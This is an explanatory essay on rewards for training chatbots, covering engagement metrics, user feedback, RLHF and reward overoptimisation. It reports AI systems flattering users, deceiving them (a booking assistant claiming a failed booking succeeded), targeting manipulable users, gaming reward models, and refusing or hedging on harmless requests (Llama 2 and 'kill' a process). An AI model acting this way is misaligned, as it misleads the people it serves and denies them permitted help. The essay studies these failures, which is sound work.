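User ratings offer some evidence on whether longer conversations are better on average. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition between university chatbots, ordinary users chatted, stopped whenever they wanted and left a rating. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.18 between length and rating for one bot, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no relationship between the two in data from the 2017 competition. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that another bot's ratings rose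 with the number of turns and then fell, perhaps because users were no longer hearing anything new.

Counting turns can still be useful because every conversation has a length, while users rated fewer than half of the 2017 conversations. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) argues that length could be the more reliable indicator, since real users choose when to stop. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) calls the number of turns a strong simple predictor of ratings, but warns that judging by it alone could encourage redundant replies that annoy people.

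*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that competing teams also added games and quizzes to their bots in 2017 to get longer conversations and higher ratings. The organisers told them twice to remove these features, then banned the features the following year. Users may well have enjoyed the quizzes, but the organisers wanted conversation, which neither length nor ratings measured. A weak correlation among bots that nobody has optimised for length therefore gives little reason to expect that training on length would improve them. When the turns come from real users, length is also one of several reactions that developers can try to learn from.

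### Where hand-written terms still help

A program can reliably recognise some faults, including repeated phrases, excessive length and the wrong language, but it can't reliably recognise a good conversation. If a developer rewarded only brevity, an empty reply would score highest, and if she rewarded only low toxicity, the remark about the sunroom would score well. These terms are useful when something else measures whether the reply is good.

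The three replies to "I didn't get the job" originally had rewards of 0.2 for "I'm sorry", 0.7 for "What happened?" and 0.9 for the helpful reply. Suppose the helpful reply is 60 words long and the others are two words each. With a penalty of 0.001 per word, the helpful reply still scores highest, at 0.84 compared with about 0.70 for the question. A 40-word version with the same content would score slightly higher, as intended. With a penalty of 0.02 per word, the helpful reply falls to −0.3 and the question scores highest. The penalty is therefore safe only while it is small compared with the differences in quality that matter.

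Developers of recent models have used hand-written terms in this limited role. The KL penalty is one example, since it doesn't measure quality. While training its 2025 reasoning model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language because the model's reasoning had begun to mix languages. The developers accepted slightly worse performance to get readable text.

Kimi k1.5, another Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained with a reward that included a length term, which compared several answers to the same problem. Before weighting, the shortest answer could gain up to half a point and the longest could lose up to half a point. A wrong answer could lose points for being long but couldn't gain any for being short. The developers could write this rule because they had a separate check on whether an answer was correct. To apply a similar rule to replies to someone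 who didn't get a job, they would first need another way to judge whether a reply helped.

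## Can users' reactions serve as the reward?

The user is an obvious source for that judgement, and she often reveals it without being asked. She may react explicitly, with a thumbs-up or a star rating, or implicitly, by laughing, saying thanks, correcting a mistake, copying the answer or coming back the next day. A developer can turn any of these reactions into a number and train the agent on it.

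Users' reactions can fail as a reward in three ways. They may be too rare to learn from. They may come mostly from certain users or concern certain kinds of reply, and so misrepresent the rest. Or they may be common and representative but show only that users enjoyed a reply, when the developer wanted to know whether it helped them. Having more users solves the first problem, but it may not solve the second and doesn't solve the third.

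### Thirty candidate rewards

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) put more than 40 neural chatbots online and trained new ones on 14,232 exchanges with users. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), collected 46,061 exchanges and chose its rewards more carefully.

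Users in the follow-up could vote each reply up or down. Jaques and colleagues also programmed 30 automatic measures. Some described the bot's message, such as whether it asked a question. Some described the user's answer, such as how often it contained "ha" or "lol", or how positive it was as scored by a network trained to predict emojis in tweets. Others compared the two. The researchers then checked which measures were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones.

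Only some of the measures passed, and eight went into the reward: the user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the bot's sentiment, questions, two measures of similarity between the messages and two of low repetition. Conversation length and specificity were not higher for upvoted replies. This is evidence against the turn count that guided XiaoIce's design, at least as a measure of single replies.

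The bots learned only from stored exchanges, because users can teach a live bot to be abusive. This makes reinforcement learning harder, since it requires estimating the value of replies that nobody has tried. Suppose there are 1,000 untried replies, each worth 0.5, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will be about 1.15, more than the value of a helpful reply worth 0.9 that users have seen. A policy that picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose a reply whose value is overestimated. Live training would correct the estimate by trying the reply, which is impossible with a fixed set of records.

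In both studies, the bot that maximised the reward without restraint constantly asked questions, such as "where did you say to me?", and made every message the maximum length. Jaques and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to use the lowest of five estimates of each future value. The other was a KL penalty, which keeps the bot close to the imitator it started from. In the follow-up, 80 paid workers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. The last column shows how positively users reacted during the chats, in standard deviations from the average.

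| Bot | Total rating | Users' measured reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Reward, no restraint | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Reward, lowest of five estimates | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Reward with KL penalty, smoother estimates of future reward | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The KL penalty helped a lot, but the imitator still got the best ratings. The bot in the last row drew the most positive reactions, as training intended, but users rated it almost five points lower than the imitator. The same thing happened with a stronger imitator, which scored 18.59, while the best bot trained from it scored 14.67.

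The rewards may not fully explain the drops. The largest drop was in diversity, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the bots to repeat a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The networks were also tiny by current standards, at 77 million parameters.

They also trained a separate bot on each reward. The bot trained to avoid repetition scored highest, at 15.48, although that reward involves no reaction from the user. The bots trained on votes, user sentiment and laughter scored between 14.28 and 14.53. With margins of error of about 2 points, these differences mean little. More surprisingly, the bot trained on votes received a lower vote score than six of the other seven. Jaques and colleagues explain that users voted too seldom to provide a good training signal, even though the instructions encouraged voting. Laughter has the same problem, since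 the 2019 paper describes it as extremely rare, though less rare than votes.

Jaques and colleagues conclude that what to optimise remains an open question. They think their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and suggest looking for rewards that develop over many turns.

### What silence means

Current products have so many users that even rare reactions are plentiful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. At that rate, a service that receives ten million messages a day would collect about 125,000 such messages.

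But a large sample can still be a biased one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, work this out for the case where a user copies a reply. They assume that a copy happens only when the user likes the reply and is also inclined to copy it:

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if she copies the reply, $Y^*$ is 1 if she likes it, and $T$ is 1 if it is the sort of reply she would copy if she liked it. The developer sees only $Y$. When $Y$ is 0, she may have disliked the reply, or she may have liked it and had no reason to copy it.

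If $p$ is the probability that she likes a reply and $q$ the probability that she is inclined to copy, the probability that she liked a reply she didn't copy is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose users like 70% of replies, whether factual answers or ordinary chat. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like but only 2% of the chat replies they like, and they never copy a reply they dislike. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer, the chance that she liked it falls from 70% to 48%, but if she doesn't copy a chat reply, the chance stays at about 70%. A developer who treats every uncopied reply as a failure will train the model to prefer the kinds of reply that people copy, so it would learn to answer "I didn't get the job" with a draft cover letter.

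Wang and colleagues train two predictors together, one for liking and one for the inclination to copy. Every uncopied reply counts partly as a success and partly as a failure, in proportions that depend on both predictions. They tested the method on three datasets of rated replies by hiding the ratings and simulating which replies users would have copied. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, their reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 15% for a model that treated every uncopied reply as a failure.

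The simulation was built on the researchers' assumptions about copying, and real users may behave differently. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated proportions are right, but those proportions are hard to estimate. The copying rate alone gives only the product of $p$ and $q$. If users copy 40% of some kind of reply, they might like 80% and copy half of those, or like 50% and copy four fifths of those. The method also assumes that a copy always means approval, but people sometimes copy a reply to show a friend how bad it is.

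Praise is biased in a different way. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared requests whose replies had earned praise with random requests, using WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test models. The requests that led to praise tended to be slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some were trying to get round its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer who simply rewarded praise would also reward the model for breaking those rules.

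### Learning from corrections

Complaints are much more common than praise, and more informative. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as a clarification or a demand for more detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. If the user who lost out on a job gets a list of interview tips and writes "I don't want advice right now", the developer learns that the reply was wrong and roughly what would have been better, whereas a vote would show only that it was wrong.

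Jin and colleagues used these messages to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When a user objected to a reply, the model rewrote it in light of the objection, and training then made the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The model also received a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their earlier conversations. On held-out conversations, an AI judge preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the model's replies after training to its replies before training in 72.6% of comparisons.

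About 14 of the 19.5 points didn't depend on what users had said, because when the model rewrote the same replies without seeing the objections, it still won 46.3% of the time after training. The gain also depended on a quality filter, which among other things discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. Without the filter, the gain shrank to 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues attribute this to harmful feedback, poor requests and objections that contradict the user's earlier instructions in the raw data. Their method therefore depends on something other than users' reactions to select which feedback to train on.

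Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea, with less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests where the original reply had drawn a complaint, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new replies. They then tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

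| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench: from scratch, with complaint | WildBench: from scratch, with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. This seems plausible. Someone who asks for a 100-word summary and then wants more detail has changed her mind, and training the model to give the longer version straight away teaches it to ignore the limit.

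These results don't directly contradict Jin and colleagues, who filtered the rewrites, trained on pairs of good and bad replies and gave the model information about each user. But they suggest that a correction is better evidence of what one user wants at one moment than of what everybody wants. Corrections are also hard to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues labelled every turn of 109 conversations by hand and found that their automatic detector identified only 36% of the feedback, and that 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

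A crude signal may be good enough if little depends on it. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), a program searches the user's next message for keywords. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count for up to +1. The score counts for less if the subject has changed abruptly, because the message may not be a reaction to the previous reply. The score only affects which of the user's stored preferences the agent looks up, such as a preference for seeing every step of a calculation, and the language model stays the same.

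This agent completed about as many mathematics and programming tasks with simulated users as a strong alternative did, and it needed less effort from the user. Hao and colleagues used a rule to guess whether a bad reaction came from the wrong preference or a poor answer. When they removed this rule, the stored picture of the user became badly distorted. The same keyword score would be risky as the main reward for open conversation, where people say thanks for almost any sympathetic remark.

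### Users who come back

Users also don't correct bad replies that please them. Companies often look instead at whether people keep using the product. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested this approach at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters.

Their chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model trained on novels, because training it on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They left it unchanged and added a small reward model. For each message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted reward. This limits the reward's influence, since picking the best of four makes any particular reply at most four times as likely as before.

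Irvine and colleagues trained three versions of the reward model on the app's logs, so nobody had to label anything. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether she would accept the reply without asking the app for a different one, and the third whether she would do both. The researchers then assigned new users to one of these versions or to the plain chatbot, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and followed them for 30 days.

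| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative to the plain chatbot and have margins of error of about 4.5 points. If 10% of the plain chatbot's users were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The groups were separate and drawn from the same pool of new users, so this is good evidence that training on reactions changes what people do.

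It is also evidence against treating all signs of engagement as the same. The version that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users, half as many as the version that hardly lengthened them. Replies that users didn't want to replace apparently brought them back much more than longer conversations did.

Explicit ratings were less useful. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Choosing replies that the reward model predicted would get at least two or three stars made conversations 9 to 10% longer, but choosing those predicted to get four stars had no clear effect on length. Ratings like these can help to avoid bad replies but hardly distinguish good ones from very good ones. Users also react to things other than the reply. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

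They argue that social chatbots should aim to engage and entertain. That goal is reasonable for a fictional character but suits an adviser or a source of comfort less well. Like a turn count, retention can be just as high for a companion that tells someone every evening that employers don't recognise her talent as for one that helps her apply for another job. If good advice gets her a job in the second week and she stops using the app, she counts as a lost user. The experiment didn't record whether users were better off.

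### When approval becomes the goal

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed poor decisions, and three days after the release the company began to withdraw the update. It explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, where sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

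In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while votes give them 0.4 and 0.9. If votes have a weight of $w$ and the primary reward $1-w$, the totals are

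$$\text{candid: } 0.9 - 0.5w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The candid reply gets the higher reward as long as $w$ is below 0.375. The votes do no visible harm at a weight of 0.3, but at 0.4 the model learns to flatter from the same votes.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that the votes had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. Afterwards the company said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the numbers looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing and let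 volunteers try some updates early.

The posts don't isolate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Paid raters can also make a model sycophantic if they prefer agreeable answers. But an experiment from a few months earlier shows that training on users' approval can cause such problems by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. For instance, a booking assistant could earn approval by claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

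In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Ordinary checks can easily miss this. If a developer reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a user from that 2%. Average satisfaction would also look fine, because the manipulated users are satisfied.

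The users in this experiment were language models whose weaknesses the researchers had chosen, so we can't tell from it how many real people would respond the same way. But it does show that a model trained on approval can find such users without anyone telling it to look. Williams and colleagues tried adding general safety training and using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The screening model has the advantage of not benefiting from the flattery, as does a person who reads the conversation afterwards and judges the reply for the user.

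## Can a reward be learned from people's judgements?

A person can judge a reply without defining what makes it good. She may see at once that "What happened?" is a better answer to "I didn't get the job" than a lecture on interview technique, but be unable to write a rule that works for other messages. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They chose conversation as their task partly for that reason. Developers can collect such judgements, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

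### Rewarding replies that pass as human

In any set of recorded human conversations, we already know that people wrote the replies. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) used this fact to build a reward in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, a year after several of them had tried the three-part formula and found it incomplete.

They trained two networks against each other. The generator writes replies. The discriminator reads a conversation $x$ with a reply $y$ and estimates the probability $Q_+(x,y)$ that a person wrote the reply. The generator learns to make this probability as high as possible:

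$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_+(x,y)\big]$$

Meanwhile, the discriminator keeps learning from new human and machine replies. It gets five updates for each generator update, so it has a chance to adapt when the generator finds a new way to produce replies that pass as human.

A single score for a whole reply is crude because it applies to every word. Suppose someone asks the generator's name and it answers "I don't know", where a person had written "I am John". A low score discourages even the word "I", which was a good start. Li and colleagues therefore scored the partial reply after each word, by having the generator finish it in five different ways and averaging the discriminator's scores. A 20-word reply needs 100 completions.

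Training also tended to collapse within a few hours. Once the discriminator recognised everything the generator wrote as machine-written, all the rewards were low, and the generator couldn't learn from them what a good reply looks like. The researchers solved this by following each reward update with a supervised update on the human reply, so the reward worked only when combined with imitation.

Judges preferred the resulting network's single replies to those of the older mutual-information system 62% of the time, and preferred the older system's replies 18% of the time. For three-turn conversations, they preferred the new network's 72% of the time and the older system's 10% of the time. The three-part formula had done about as well on whole conversations but had hardly improved single replies.

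However, a reply can pass as human without being good. Li and colleagues trained a separate evaluator to tell human replies from machine ones. A system that it couldn't distinguish from people would fool it 50% of the time, and their best network fooled it 9.8% of the time. A model that simply imitated human replies, choosing its words by random sampling, reached 37.2%, although some of its replies were incoherent or ungrammatical, including one that consisted mostly of the word "objects".

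Even a perfect discriminator would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the generator gave the three replies to "I didn't get the job." in exactly the recorded proportions. The discriminator could then do no better than chance, and "I'm sorry" would receive the same 0.5 as the helpful reply. Training on this reward would therefore produce another model that imitates the recorded replies. The reward would also not penalize invented experiences, such as Meena's move to Hawaii.

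Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, tried a simpler version. They took PersonaChat conversations, swapped some replies for random ones from other conversations, and scored each original reply +1 and each replacement −1. They then trained a network to predict each conversation's total score. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual totals only when it was given at least ten sentences of the conversation, and 25 worked best. Judging open conversation evidently requires more than the last message. But this reward, too, gives +1 to any reply a person made in its original context, however unhelpful.

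### Turning comparisons into scores

To reward replies that are better than those most people write, developers need judgements of quality. They often show someone two replies and ask which is better. A comparison forces a choice, whereas star ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale, as they did on Chai's app.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each reply a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

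$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If "What happened?" has a score of 1.2 and "I'm sorry" has 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that 69% of people will prefer the question. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces the score. For each comparison, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

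where $r_w$ is the score of the reply the rater preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other. With the scores above, a rater who picks the question adds 0.37 to the loss, and one who picks "I'm sorry" adds 1.17. Each choice pushes the two scores in its own direction, and an unexpected choice pushes harder. The pushes cancel out when the predicted share matches the actual one. Because the model learns from many different conversations, it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

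These scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can show which of two replies is better but not whether either is good.

### InstructGPT

The best-known demonstration of this method is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example replies for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of its replies to each request. Ranking nine replies yields 36 comparisons, which makes efficient use of a rater's time. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

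In 73.4% of comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. They also preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of a few people.

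Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had professional writers compose the assistant's side of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the company model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, whereas a perfect imitator of the writers would have been preferred 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this result may not carry over to real tasks, but it illustrates why developers wanted a reward as well as examples.

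InstructGPT is weaker evidence about open conversation, because only 8.4% of the requests used to train its reward model were chat, and the reward model scored one reply at a time. The trained model also sometimes hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and mentioned the pumpkin's destruction as one possibility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from telling raters to reward humility.

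### One score for people who disagree

When two of InstructGPT's contractors compared the same replies, they agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy, which may be close to the highest accuracy possible. If every pair of replies divided raters equally, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual rater about 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would match only about 73% of the time. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model's errors come from a weak model or from disagreement among raters.

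When raters disagree, the reward model reduces their disagreement to a single difference in scores. If 60% of raters prefer a warm style and 40% a brisk one, the fitted difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of the warm style. A policy that purely maximises this reward then uses the warm style every time, and would do the same if the split were 51% to 49%.

A KL penalty keeps some of the brisk replies but doesn't match them to the users who prefer them. If the starting model uses both styles equally and $\beta = 1$, the best policy is warm 60% of the time. Assuming users share the raters' tastes, a user then gets the style she prefers with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. This is worse than always being warm, which would suit 60% of users. To do better than 60%, the policy would need information about which style each user prefers.

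The fitted difference also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the 60% have only a slight preference and the 40% strongly dislike the warm style, the difference is still 0.41 in favour of warmth. Bai and colleagues recorded the strength of each preference, but they used it only to discard the weakest ones and counted the rest equally.

Ouyang and colleagues ask whose preferences their model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied the requests. To save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so the data don't show where others would have disagreed. The contractors also had to guess what the user wanted.

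### Being helpful without causing harm

Raters who judge different qualities can also give one reward model conflicting training signals. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the rejected one.

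A reward model trained only on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because people judge the same reply differently depending on the request. They reject "I can't answer that" when someone wants help with a letter but prefer it when someone wants help with a robbery. Reward models trained on both sets learned to distinguish these situations, and larger models learned this more easily. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model but only 1.5% in their largest.

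An agent trained with a good reward model can still balance helpfulness and harmlessness badly. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness, because refusing is easy to learn and earns nearly the highest score on harmful requests, while being helpful is difficult.

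Their data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well, such as by explaining the problem and talking the user out of it. The researchers partly corrected this imbalance by using more requests for help in reinforcement learning. They suggested that future work ask raters for the best possible reply to a harmful request.

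### A taste for agreement

In the helpfulness comparisons the raters were also the users, so they may have favoured replies that agreed with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice.

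Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

A preference six percentage points above chance can still have a large effect after training. If people prefer an agreeable reply to an equally good candid one 56% of the time, the fitted reward is 0.24 higher for the agreeable reply. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, training on this reward with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ produces a policy that gives the agreeable reply 92% of the time.

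Real training is less predictable than this example because the score reflects many features. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies more strongly against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also found sycophancy in all five assistants of the time that they tested, each trained partly on human feedback. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

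Later models still have this problem. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a correct answer because a user objected. Every version with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones. Further training includes imitation as well as learning from preferences, so raters' judgements may be only part of the cause.

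It is also unclear how much users mind sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that studies of sycophancy don't measure how people perceive the replies. Abandoning a correct answer is a fault however users perceive it. But when someone says she was treated unfairly in an interview, one reader may see an agreeable reply as flattery and another as kindness.

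### Pushing the score too far

A reward model may also make mistakes that no rater would make. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training exploits these mistakes. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised replies against the smaller models.

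The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the program simply picked the highest-scoring of $n$ candidate replies, the true score closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). The first term is the gain from better replies, and the second is the damage from exploiting errors. With invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives these results.

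| Candidates per message | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the best of 60,000 candidates is hardly better than the best of four. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the pattern also occurs when developers train directly on comparisons without a reward model.

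Random errors alone needn't cause a decline. If true quality and the errors are both normally distributed and vary equally, replies that score 2 points above the mean are really only 1 point above it on average, but higher-scoring replies are still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline requires another kind of error. For example, the reward model might badly overrate certain unusual replies that become common only under heavy optimisation.

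Bai and colleagues give an example of such a reply. They compare two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation with several wrong numbers. Their reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. People had written both answers for a test, so the answers were unlike the replies in the training data.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. It limited the damage but didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. They warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their settings.

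### Objective mismatch

In all these experiments, what a developer trains for differs from what she wants. Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the agent with different tests. They tend to assume that progress at one stage carries over to the next, but Lambert and Calandra argue that nobody has shown this.

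Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Training on the reward had apparently made it wary of the word "kill". InstructGPT was trained and evaluated on different priorities, because its raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Lambert and Calandra ran no experiments for this paper, so the paper is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for judging how serious it is. They recommend testing reward models directly, for instance by checking whether the scores stay reliable on unfamiliar replies.

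In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to people (excerpted in Willison, 2024). He said developers couldn't train a model against it for long before the model learned to game it. He also said nobody had convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with a real reward in an open domain, because it was hard to see what that reward would be for summarising an article or telling a joke.

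Developers have since trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on problems with checkable answers, but jokes and replies to bad news still have no correct answer to check against. The phrase "vibe check" also seems a little unfair to the early results. A moderate amount of training on people's judgements of replies was enough for raters to prefer InstructGPT to its predecessor, which was trained by imitation, by almost three to one.

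### What can be repaired

The simplest remedy is to collect more comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

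where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may diverge from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the gain grows by only about 41%, and only if developers also let the policy move further. This relation fitted their results very well, although a model again stood in for people.

Comparisons of an agent's latest replies may be more valuable than additional comparisons of its earlier ones. As an agent improves, its replies become unlike those used to train the reward model. Bai and colleagues therefore updated the agent and the reward model about once a week and had crowdworkers compare the new agent's replies. To test whether this helped, they trained one agent on about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original model, and another on the same number of comparisons, two thirds of which came from improved versions.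 Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second agent.

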